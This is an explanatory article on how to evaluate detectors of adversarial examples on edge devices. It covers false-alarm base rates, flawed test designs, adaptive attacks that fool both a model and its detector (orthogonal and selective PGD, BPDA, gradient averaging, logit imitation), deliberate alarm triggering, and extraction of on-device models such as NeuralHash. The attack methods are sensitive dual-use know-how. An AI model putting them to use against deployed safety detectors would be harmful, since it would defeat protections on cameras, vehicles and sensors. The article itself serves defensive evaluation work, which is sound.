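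*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack as successful only if it both fools the model and passes the detector. Its measure, SR@N, is the share of attack attempts that succeed when the detector's threshold is set to flag N% of normal inputs. If 90 of 100 attempts fool the model and the detector catches 60 of those 90 at a 5% false positive rate, SR@5 is 30%.

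One of the detectors they tested shows how far this measure can differ from the area. Its designers plant weaknesses, called honeypots, in the model during training. Attacks tend to converge on these weaknesses and produce activations that the detector recognises. The area was 0.994 against the fast gradient sign method, but SR@5 was 100% against an attack designed with the detector in mind. The detector scored the new adversarial images as more normal than real normal images, and the curve stayed below the diagonal until the false positive rate passed 70%.

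Bryniarski and colleagues also report SR@50, an extreme setting at which the detector rejects half of all normal inputs. The attack still succeeded 93% of the time according to their table, but more than 99.9% of the time according to their text.

For a fixed set of attack inputs, lowering the false positive rate can only let more attacks through. An SR@5 of 100% therefore means that the detector also fails at every lower false positive rate. A low SR@5 is less conclusive. A 5% false positive rate is far too high for most cameras, and more attacks will pass at a usable rate. The attack may also have been weak. An SR@5 of 20% is impressive if the attack always succeeds without the detector, but not if it succeeds only 25% of the time.

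### How many alarms are real

At 30 frames a second, a camera processes 108,000 frames an hour. A false positive rate of 1% gives 1,080 false alarms in that time. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 99% of adversarial frames but also flags about 1% of clean ones. In an hour, or about 100,000 frames, it will catch about one adversarial frame and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The table shows how this fraction changes with the false positive rate.

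| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1,080 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 91% |

The false positive rate in the last row, one in a million, is roughly what a designer needs for one false alarm every ten hours. The table overstates the detector's performance because it keeps the true positive rate at 99% throughout, although raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would usually lower the true positive rate too. Even at one false alarm every ten hours per camera, a manufacturer with 10,000 such cameras in use would get 1,000 false alarms an hour.

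Nobody knows the true value of π for most devices. Many will never be attacked, so every alarm they raise will be false. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives one of the few real figures in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. That is only about 2%, even though criminals constantly attack such systems and the detector had already singled out the doubtful cases.

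A device that takes readings less often can tolerate a higher false positive rate. A thermometer that takes one reading a minute produces about 14 false alarms a day at a 1% rate. Limiting it to one false alarm every ten hours requires a rate of one in 600.

### Several flagged frames in a row

If false alarms were independent, waiting for three flagged frames in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 1% on one normal frame to 0.01³, or one in a million, on three.

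But whatever causes one false positive usually lasts. Suppose the frame after a false positive has a 90% chance of being one too, because the sun is still in the lens. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the false positives come in runs that average ten frames. About 108 runs begin every hour, and 81% of them last at least three frames. The device therefore raises about 87 false alarms an hour instead of one every nine hours.

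To get down to one false alarm every ten hours, the device would have to wait for 68 flagged frames in a row, which takes 2.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 31 metres in that time. Any attack shorter than 2.3 seconds would go unnoticed, and so would a longer one if a missed frame kept the run from reaching 68. Requiring most of the recent frames to be flagged, instead of all of them, solves the problem of missed frames but not that of short attacks.

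A designer can measure this effect by running the complete rule, including the waiting, on long continuous recordings. Multiplying single-frame error rates gives the wrong answer.

### What zero false alarms proves

A test that produces no false alarms doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent normal inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

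(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal inputs, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no false alarms in 300 normal inputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7 / n.

Paul and Zuzak observed no false alarms in their tests of AdvScan, but only the normal inputs count towards n. The totals suggest that 6,400 of the 318,400 test inputs were normal, which puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about one in 2,100, or 51 false alarms an hour at 30 inputs a second. Even if all the inputs had been normal, the bound would be 9.4 in a million, or about one false alarm an hour. The real rate may be much lower, but the test is too small to establish that.

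Smaller test sets give even weaker evidence of a low false positive rate. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial examples from the way an input passes through the network, uses 200 normal test images for each attack on CIFAR-10. Even with no false alarms on those 200 images, the false positive rate could still be 1.5%, or 1,620 false alarms an hour at 30 inputs per second. Using all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set could, at best, show a rate below 0.03%.

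Showing that the false alarm rate is below one in a million takes 3 million normal frames without a false alarm, which is 28 hours of video. Neighbouring frames are so alike that the test really needs much more video than that. Birhan's thermometer test has the same problem, because its 3,569 test windows came from 3,600 readings and each window shared all but one of its readings with the next. The data contain only about 120 windows that don't overlap. If no window had caused a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be closer to 3 / 120, or 2.5%, than to the 0.08% that 3,569 independent windows would give.

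### Faults in the test data

Many researchers test a detector on the same attack they used to train it. In its main setting, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* trains a separate detector for each of five attacks and tests it on new images altered by the same attack. A device couldn't choose among the five detectors, because the attack isn't known in advance. In a second setting, which is closer to real use, the paper trains a detector on projected gradient descent and tests it on the other four attacks.

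A test of whether a detector generalizes needs attacks that differ substantially from those it was trained on. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on the fast gradient sign method. The detector's macro-F1, the mean of its F1 scores for normal and adversarial inputs, averaged 99.25% on other gradient attacks, many of them variants of that method. It was 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper likens to physical attacks.

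Yang and colleagues used 16 combinations of training and test data so that detectors would be tested on attacks they weren't trained on. Their four attacks allow only 12 pairs in which the training and test attacks differ, so the other four combinations are presumably tests on their mixed set, which may include the training attack. *NeuroTrace* also trains one detector on a mixture of attacks, but does not call it "attack-agnostic" because it was trained on examples of every attack in the test. To test transfer, the paper trains on white-box attacks and tests on black-box ones, and vice versa.

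Real attackers may use none of these methods. In the phishing case that NIST describes, the attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using gradients to alter them.

A second mistake is to count attacks that never fooled the model. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 altered images, of which 400 fool the model. The detector catches all 600 that don't, perhaps because they are heavily distorted, and 200 of the 400 that do. The reported true positive rate is 80%, but the detector stops only half of the successful attacks. Kolli and colleagues' scores for their car-key detector seem to have this problem, because they cover all the altered inputs, and the undefended network still correctly classified 75% of those made with projected gradient descent. *Learning to Verify* avoids the problem by keeping only successful attacks, 1,000 for each evaluation.

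Splitting one recording at random between training and testing also inflates the score. If a ten-minute flight is cut into half-second windows and 80% of them are chosen at random for training, about 96% of the test windows will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Alegbeleye and colleagues avoided this in their GPS spoofing study by reserving whole flights for testing.

The normal data used to score detectors often lack readings taken in bad weather or from worn parts. Benmachiche and colleagues found that studies of embedded anomaly detectors often use fixed, stored datasets, which miss such changes. The AdvScan paper reports zero false alarms but no test on an aged chip.

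A few hours of bad conditions can produce most of a detector's false alarms. Suppose a camera has a false positive rate of 0.1% in clear weather and 10% in fog, and there is fog 3% of the time. The overall rate is 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 10% ≈ 0.4%, about four times the clear-weather rate. The camera raises three false alarms a second while the fog lasts. A useful test therefore reports the false positive rate for each condition as well as the average.

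### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

An attacker who wants a machine to stop only needs an input with g(x) > τ, which is usually much easier to produce than one that changes the model's answer and also escapes detection.

For example, interference far weaker than in Zhang and colleagues' attacks could trigger the detector that reads a camera's covered black pixels, perhaps without visibly changing the image. Waiting for several flagged frames before responding wouldn't help, because the attacker can keep the signal on.

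The damage an attacker can do by triggering alarms depends on how the device responds. If a machine needs 20 minutes to restart after an alarm, three one-second triggers an hour keep it off continuously. If the device drops flagged frames, a constant trigger leaves it with no frames to use. If it switches to another sensor, the attacker can choose which sensor it relies on. Repeated alarms can also lead the operator to raise the threshold or switch the detector off, which makes a real attack easier.

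An attacker can set off the detector on purpose to put the device out of action. The true and false positive rates don't measure this, because the attacker's input is not normal and doesn't fool the model. A tester can measure it separately by finding the weakest manipulation that sets off the alarm and recording how long the device then stays out of action. If the device slows down instead of stopping, the attacker gains less, but the device is also less protected during a real attack.

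### What the EU and NIST require or recommend

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

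The article sets no minimum true positive rate or maximum false positive rate, and it doesn't specify how much the attacker in a test should know. It leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. It lists fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but it also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's performance. A provider whose fail-safe is an emergency stop may therefore have to consider attackers who trigger alarms on purpose.

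These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

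NIST gives more specific advice on testing in its taxonomy, which is not legally binding. It notes that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes published results "routinely incomparable", and recommends measuring accuracy, robustness and other properties together. A detector that catches more attacks but raises more false alarms is not clearly an improvement. NIST also describes detecting attacks as an ongoing challenge and calls for tests against strong adaptive attacks. Researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, but this takes so much time and effort that many defences look strong when published and fail soon afterwards.

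## Attacks designed to pass both the model and the detector

An adaptive attacker has a harder search than an ordinary one. The attacker starts from a normal input x and needs an x′ that meets three conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = k and g(x′) ≤ τ

The attack needs a change that stays within the size limit, makes the model give the wrong label k, and gets the detector to accept the input. The size limit is easy to enforce because projected gradient descent moves any value that has changed too much back to the limit. The model's label and the detector's score are harder to control together because a change that helps with one can hurt the other.

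### An example with two readings

Suppose a device takes two readings, a and b, which are both 0 in normal operation. The model gives a wrong answer when 3a + b ≥ 3, and the detector flags the input when a > 0.6.

An attacker who doesn't know about the detector looks for the smallest change that fools the model, which is (0.9, 0.3), with a length of √(0.9² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.95. The detector flags it because 0.9 is more than 0.6. Shrinking the attack doesn't help, because at two-thirds of its size it becomes (0.6, 0.2), which the detector accepts, but 3a + b is then only 2 and the model answers correctly. Paul and Zuzak's test of AdvScan shrank standard attacks, so it could have missed a successful attack for the same reason.

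An attacker who knows the detector can choose (0.6, 1.2) instead. The model errs because 3 × 0.6 + 1.2 = 3, and the detector accepts the input because a is not above 0.6. Passing the detector increases the length of the change to 1.34, which is 1.41 times that of the smallest attack.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on how much the attacker can change the readings. If each reading can change by at most 1.0, the highest value of 3a + b that the detector accepts is 3 × 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8. Under this limit, no input passes both the model and the detector, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Without the detector, (0.9, 0.3) would still have fooled the model.

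### Why a weighted sum can fail

The usual way to search for such an input is to combine both goals in one number and minimise it:

L(F(x′), k) + λ · g(x′)

The loss L falls as the model's output moves towards the wrong label k, and g falls as the detector rates the input as more normal. The weight λ sets how much g counts relative to L.

This search can use up the permitted change on one goal and fail at the other, which Bryniarski and colleagues call "perturbation waste". In the example, let each reading change by up to 1.5, so that (0.6, 1.2) is allowed. If −(3a + b) serves as the loss and a as the detector's score, the attacker minimises

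λa − (3a + b) = (λ − 3)a − b

The search always raises b to 1.5, and λ decides what happens to a:

- If λ is below 3, a also rises to 1.5. The model is fooled by a wide margin, but the detector flags the input.
- If λ is above 3, a falls to −1.5. The detector accepts the input by a wide margin, but the model answers correctly.
- If λ is exactly 3, a has no effect on the sum and stays at 0. The model again answers correctly.

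No value of λ leads to (0.6, 1.2). With real models and detectors, which are more complex, some value often works, but the attacker doesn't know it in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that λ must suit both the start and the end of the search, and sometimes no single value does. A tester who tries a few values and gives up may conclude that the detector is robust when only the search has failed.

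One remedy is to stop counting each goal once the attacker has reached it. In the example, the attacker could minimise

max(0, 3 − 3a − b) + λ · max(0, a − 0.6)

This sum is zero for every input that passes both the model and the detector, and positive for every other input.

### Selective and orthogonal updates

Bryniarski and colleagues removed λ. Their selective method checks the model's answer before every step. If the model doesn't yet give the label k, the step reduces L. Otherwise it reduces g, so the search doesn't reduce L more than necessary.

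The search can still undo most of its own progress. From (0.9, 0.3), a step that lowers a by 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.3), where the model is right again. The shortest step that fools the model again leads to (0.89, 0.33), which reverses nine-tenths of the reduction in a. The search needs 30 such pairs of steps to bring a down to 0.6.

The orthogonal method avoids this by removing the part of each step that would affect the other goal. When the model already gives the label k, the search moves against

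∇g − [(∇g · ∇L) / (∇L · ∇L)] ∇L

When the model doesn't, ∇g and ∇L swap roles. In the example, removing the part of the step that would change 3a + b turns a plain reduction of a into a step of (−0.1, +0.3). Three such steps lead from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.6, 1.2). In a neural network the gradients change along the way, so the steps keep the other quantity only approximately constant.

### Ten detectors in 2017

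In adaptive testing, most searches for inputs that evade a detector have failed until someone improved the search. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, whose researchers had often relied on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. They first used their own stronger attack without accounting for the detectors, and six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed. One detector, a network that reads the model's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of normal images.

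For the attack with full knowledge, they merged some detectors with the protected model. The merged model has one extra class, "adversarial", with the score

(d + 1) · m

where d is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the input, and m is the highest score of any ordinary class. The extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the input, so an ordinary attack on the merged model finds inputs that pass both. The table compares five cases. The last column shows how much larger the average change to the image had to be, in L2 distance, once the attacker had to get past the detector.

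| Detector | Images | Attacks stopped when the attacker ignored it | Extra change needed when the attacker knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on adversarial images | MNIST | 98% | 13% |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 34% |
| Blurring before classification | MNIST | 80% | None |
| Uncertainty with parts of the model switched off | MNIST | 75% | 80% |
| Uncertainty with parts of the model switched off | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 400% |

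Blurring added nothing because an attacker can treat the blur as one more layer of the model and follow the gradient through it.

The uncertainty measure, from Feinman and colleagues, came closest to working. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. They traced the failure to their loss function, whose values varied too much in scale for the search to balance them. They then made several fixed copies of the model, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images were five times as large as without the detector, but still too small to see.

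Some detectors relied on a peculiarity of the test data instead of a property of attacks. One used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a mix of standard patterns, and identified adversarial digits by their unusual amounts of the least important patterns. On MNIST, those patterns lie mostly in the border pixels, which are almost always black in normal images and slightly brighter in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared.

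Another test measured the maximum mean discrepancy between sets of normal and adversarial images and found no significant difference on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images in a set. *FeatureLens* still uses this statistic as one of its 51 numbers, although the other 50 may make up for its weakness.

### Imitating normal inputs

By 2019, more researchers were testing their own detectors against adaptive attacks, but those attacks could fail to test the detector properly. Roth and colleagues presented a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the model's logits change. Logits are the raw scores for each class before they are converted into probabilities. Noise tends to undo part of an adversarial change, so the score of the true class rises. They reported that the detector caught 99% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. They also suggested an adaptive attack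 that looks for changes that survive the noise.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) instead made adversarial examples that imitate normal images. The attack recorded the average logits of normal images in each class, with and without noise, then searched for a small change that gave an image the average logits of the wrong class. At one noise level and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 99.9% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples, 48.8% of those made to survive noise, and only 2.2% of the imitations. A version of the detector retrained on imitations also failed once the attacker adapted to it.

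*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why the earlier attack on the same detector fell short. The detector flags an image if noise easily changes the model's answer or if the model is unusually confident. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the change to the image, so its images lie close to the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the answer. Projected gradient descent continues past that boundary, so its images make the model too confident. Adding noise during projected gradient descent helps the images pass the noise test, but the model remains too confident. An image whose logits match those of a real image passes both tests.

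This detector would be too slow for most edge devices anyway. Hosseini and colleagues used 256 noisy copies of each image, and a model that takes 20 milliseconds per run would need about five seconds to process them.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Several were detectors, and nearly all had come with an adaptive test. The researchers got past all 13, at least partly, using well-known methods. The teams behind 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

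One was a detector for speech recognition, the only defence outside image classification that Tramèr and colleagues had seen at those conferences. An adversarial recording makes the software transcribe a phrase that the attacker chose. The detector transcribes the start of the recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In a normal recording the two match, but an adversarial change may work only when the software processes the whole recording.

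The designers' own adaptive attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the sound. That should have been a warning, because an attacker who can replace the whole recording can always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had been carried out incorrectly, but couldn't confirm this because the designers had not released the code for the attack.

Their own attack combined two goals in a simple sum, so that the full recording would produce the target phrase and its opening part would produce the beginning of that phrase. Because the detector might pick the length of the opening at random, they attacked three lengths at once: a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recording. The attack succeeded every time. Evading the detector increased the median change to the recording by only 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps.

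Another detector, by Hu and colleagues, flagged an image if noise changed the model's answer too much, or if an attack on that image needed too many steps to change the label. They tested it with an adaptive attack that added four goals together without weighting them properly, so one goal probably dominated the rest. Their version of projected gradient descent also left out the usual sign function, which made its steps tiny whenever the model was confident.

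Tramèr and colleagues avoided the combined sum. They made an image x′ that the model misclassified with high confidence and mixed it with the original:

xₐ = αx′ + (1 − α)x

They then searched for a value of α at which the image passed both tests. If the image resisted noise but needed too many steps, they moved it closer to the original. If it failed the noise test, they moved it further away. On CIFAR-10, this cut the model's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught nothing. The right α was sometimes below 0.0001, so even trying 1,000 evenly spaced values could miss it.

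Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating any of these attacks as a standard test, because a designer can always build a weak defence that stops one particular attack. Automated tools don't solve this, since many can't be applied directly to detectors.

### Gradients that a detector hides

Many attacks follow the gradient, but some detectors include steps that have no useful gradient, such as counting, decision trees, or the rounding in feature squeezing. An attack that relies on gradients fails against these detectors even if they are easy to fool. Costa and Pinto found that rounding to 8 bits, which is common on edge devices, can make an attack appear to fail.

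An attacker can replace a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, usually through backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real step to calculate the score and uses the approximation only to calculate the gradient. This works only if the approximation behaves much like the real step.

Attackers can also get around a defence that destroys the gradient by averaging gradients over nearby inputs. One of the 13 defences kept only the strongest activations in each layer to destroy the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points near each image, which gave the attack a clear direction. The model's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

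Hidden gradients often leave signs in published results, such as a single-step attack that does better than one with many small steps. Kolli and colleagues' results for car keys show this pattern, so they may never have tested their detector against a properly working attack.

### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tried their selective and orthogonal methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives SR@5, the attack's success rate when the detector flags 5% of normal inputs, with each pixel changed by at most 1% of the brightness range.

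| Detector | What it checks | Original tests | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot defence | Activations linked to planted weaknesses | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activation patterns in the later layers | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second model that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
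| Steganalysis detector | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

Every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 3.1%, a common limit in such tests. They attribute the earlier failures to attacks that kept optimizing for one goal, either fooling the model or evading the detector, after reaching it, while the other was still unmet. Neither of their two methods was best in every case, as the results for Dense Layer Analysis show, so a tester should try both.

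The steganalysis detector also lacked usable gradients, because it rounds the differences between neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pair of differences occurs. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a smooth approximation, and replaced the final classifier, which combined many simple ones, with a small neural network. The 98.8% result therefore shows that the pixel statistics are a weak basis for detection, but it doesn't prove that the complete original detector would have failed as badly.

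### Detectors reported to survive

One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested was only partly broken. It uses a separate detector for each class, trained on adversarial examples. The designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker has to fool only the detector for the label the model gives. When Tramèr and colleagues concentrated on that detector, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, at a false positive rate of 5%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only another percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would achieve much more, partly because the defence was simple and showed no sign of hidden gradients.

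*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) reports better results for a detector that follows an input's path through the model. It suits residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the numbers it receives. The detector records each correction's size and angle to a fixed direction. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the path as normal or adversarial.

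Two adaptive attacks started from adversarial images that the detector had caught. In the first, the attacker saw only the model's label or a "detected" message and searched by trial and error. This made 16.5% of the images pass on an ordinary network and 6.8% on a network trained to make its corrections as small as possible. In the second, the attacker knew which measurements the detector used. The attacker first found a set of measurements that the detector's random forest accepted, then looked for an image that produced them. This made 14% of the images pass on the specially trained network.

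Karkar and colleagues conclude that the detector still catches at least 85% of successful attacks, but that figure applies to the specially trained network. On the ordinary network, the detector caught 98.6% of successful Carlini-Wagner examples before the adaptive attack, so it would catch about 82% under that attack.

The tests were also weaker than those that broke the earlier detectors. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the attack with more knowledge had to aim for one set of measurements found in advance, although many others might also have passed the detector. Karkar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack written for random forests, or one that used a different loss, could do better. An attacker could also train a small neural network to imitate the forest and follow its gradient, as Bryniarski and colleagues did with the steganalysis detector. Until someone tries this,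 the 85% is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent detector papers more often include a joint attack from the start. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one neural network to another, uses one for its final evaluation. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a model's layers. The attacker knew both the model and the detector, and used BPDA to replace the steps that might block gradients. With the weight λ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the detector's robust accuracy was between 20.7% and 23.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. Because λ made little difference, a poor choice of weight probably didn't weaken the attack. The paper also ran an attack without gradients, but that attack targeted only the model's output, so its results can't rule out hidden gradients in the detector.

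*Learning to Verify* gives the clearest picture of how much a detector might keep. It adds a second model, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the protected model and trains on attacks aimed at both. The detector flags an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the protected model's answer. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it caught the following shares of successful attacks:

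| Images | Projected gradient descent | Two related attacks not used in training | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 38.6% and 39.0% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 42.1% and 43.0% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 46.9% | 47.0% and 46.9% | 62.0% |

The detector's similar results on the first three attacks are weak evidence that it generalises, because all three follow gradients under the same L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps. The L2 attack is a better test, and the detector failed almost completely against it on the two sets of small images.

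Image size may explain why STL-10 was different. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by up to 8 steps gives an L2 distance of at most 1.7. The L2 attack was allowed a distance of 3.0, much more than in the attacks used to train the verifier. STL-10 images normally have 27,648 values, which raises the maximum for the training attacks to 5.2, above the L2 attack's limit. The 62% may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack on those images rather than better detection.

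Stateful detectors compare each query with earlier ones to notice an attacker searching by trial and error. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS, an adaptive attack on such detectors, succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, "which defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". That is true if a person checks the image, but many edge devices process inputs without anyone watching. On those devices, a noisy image that changes the decision may serve the attacker just as well.

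All of these results come from images. Adaptive tests on sound, lidar and time series are much rarer. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the speech detector remains one of the few cases outside vision where independent researchers attacked both a model and its detector.

### From digital images to physical sensors

An attacker who edits a digital image can set every pixel separately. One who points a laser at a lidar or plays a sound near a gyroscope has far less control, which can help the detector.

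In the two-reading example, suppose a sound always moves reading a three times as far as reading b, and the attacker can change only the volume. The model errs when the readings reach (0.9, 0.3), and the detector flags that input and every louder one. Even an attacker who knows the detector cannot reach (0.6, 1.2). But if the sound moves b twice as far as a, turning up the volume reaches (0.6, 1.2), which gets past the detector even if the attacker knows nothing about it. Evasion therefore depends on whether the attacker can physically make a change that the detector misses.

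The attacker's imprecision also helps the detector. Suppose each reading can end up 0.1 above or below the attacker's aim. To be sure of success, the attacker has to aim for a of at most 0.5 and 3a + b of at least 3.4. The smallest attack that does this is (0.5, 1.9), with a length of 1.96. Without the detector, an equally reliable attack would need a length of 1.08. The detector therefore makes the attack 1.83 times as large, compared with 1.41 times when the attacker has perfect control.

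Attackers can plan for such variation by averaging over many conditions, as they do for printed patches. Carlini and Wagner used a similar idea against the detector that switches off random parts of the model. In both cases the attack usually has to be larger. Zheng and colleagues found that randomness also helped in patch detection, since DIFFender, which uses a random image generator, was less susceptible to adaptive attacks than NutNet.

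Physical conditions can also help the attacker. Digital tests limit the change to each pixel, for example to 8 brightness steps, so that a person won't notice it. A patch on a jacket can change the pixels it covers by any amount, and a false GPS signal only has to produce a plausible position. In the example, the detector was secure when each reading could change by at most 1.0 but failed when the limit was 1.2. On a real device, that limit depends on the attacker's equipment and the sensor's range, and the designer may not know it. Sensor noise also often forces a higher threshold, which makes it easier for the attacker to avoid detection.

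The evidence for physical attacks that account for a detector is thin and mixed. Many adaptive patch tests, including the one in *SpaNN*, used digital photographs. The attack on the speech detector changed the recording directly, by a median of 46 steps out of 65,536, and playing the recording through a loudspeaker could easily add echoes larger than those changes. But Jung and Yoon kept false GPS positions within the range that a drone's navigation software accepts. Their attacker had to control only a few numbers and chose them using data from a sensor attached to the vehicle. A detector that monitors a few predictable quantities may therefore be easier to fool physically than one that monitors thousands of pixels, even though the attacker has less control over the sensor.

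## How an attacker learns what a shipped detector does

Adaptive attacks require some knowledge of the detector, and anyone can start gaining it by buying a product that contains the detector. The buyer can test inputs at home for as long as they like, and the manufacturer never sees the failed attempts. At 30 frames a second, a camera would take 36 seconds to process the 1,080 queries that MohajerAnsari and colleagues typically needed for one patch. An input that passes on one unit will probably pass on every other unit with the same software.

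Testing physical attacks takes longer, because the attacker has to print a pattern or aim a laser for each attempt. Some attackers avoid this by feeding data in behind the sensor. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax fraud from 2018 in which two people deceived a Chinese facial recognition system by using a modified phone that bypassed its camera and passed artificial faces straight to the software. This apparently let them try as often as they liked.

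An attacker can learn what a detector does by copying it off the device, by building an imitation from its outputs, or by reading about the method it uses.

### Copying the detector out of the device

A device has to store its detector, usually in flash memory. If the manufacturer leaves that memory readable, someone who has the device can copy the contents. Huckelberry and colleagues rated attacks on microcontrollers on a standard 10-point severity scale, giving 4.6 to copying the memory and 4.2 to imitating a model from its outputs. They classed copying as the less complex attack.

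Both scores are moderate partly because the scale counts the need for physical access as an obstacle, but an attacker can get that access by buying a unit. The scores also reflect the harm to only one device, although a copy of its detector helps an attacker against every identical device.

Many microcontrollers have built-in safeguards that stop others from reading their memory, but the manufacturer has to use them. Many of the smallest chips lack a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software can't read. Researchers have also paid little attention to security. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers, but only nine on its security.

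A detector can also leak without anyone opening a device. An attacker on a nearby network may be able to intercept a software update that contains the model. Eykholt and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which left source code and passwords exposed on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's models.

### Apple's NeuralHash

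The best-documented copying of an on-device model is that of Apple's NeuralHash in August 2021. NeuralHash was part of a system Apple had just announced to find known child sexual abuse images among photos that people upload to iCloud. It runs on the user's device and turns each photo into a 96-bit hash, which should stay the same even if the photo is resized or compressed. NeuralHash recognises known images rather than manipulated ones, so it isn't a detector in the sense used here, but it also runs on hardware that an attacker may own.

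A neural network with 1.8 million parameters first reduces the photo to a list z of 128 numbers. A fixed matrix B turns these into 96 numbers, and the sign of each number gives one bit:

hᵢ = 1 if (B · z)ᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

In its security review of the system, Apple (2021) wrote that all users worldwide would get the same signed software and that security researchers could inspect it. This was meant to reassure people that Apple couldn't give selected users a different version. But identical software also meant that a weakness found on one device would exist on all of them. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* notes that any real effort to conceal the algorithm would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could check it.

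Within weeks of the announcement, a GitHub user, Asuhariet Ygvar, published a working reconstruction of NeuralHash. OSnews dates this to 17 August, and the press reports in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) to 18 August. The code had already shipped in iOS 14.3, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021). Hours after the reconstruction appeared, another user, Cory Cornelius, produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash.

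Apple replied that the NeuralHash version affected by hash collisions was a generic version, not the final one, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Apple also said that a second, non-public algorithm on its servers would check any matches.

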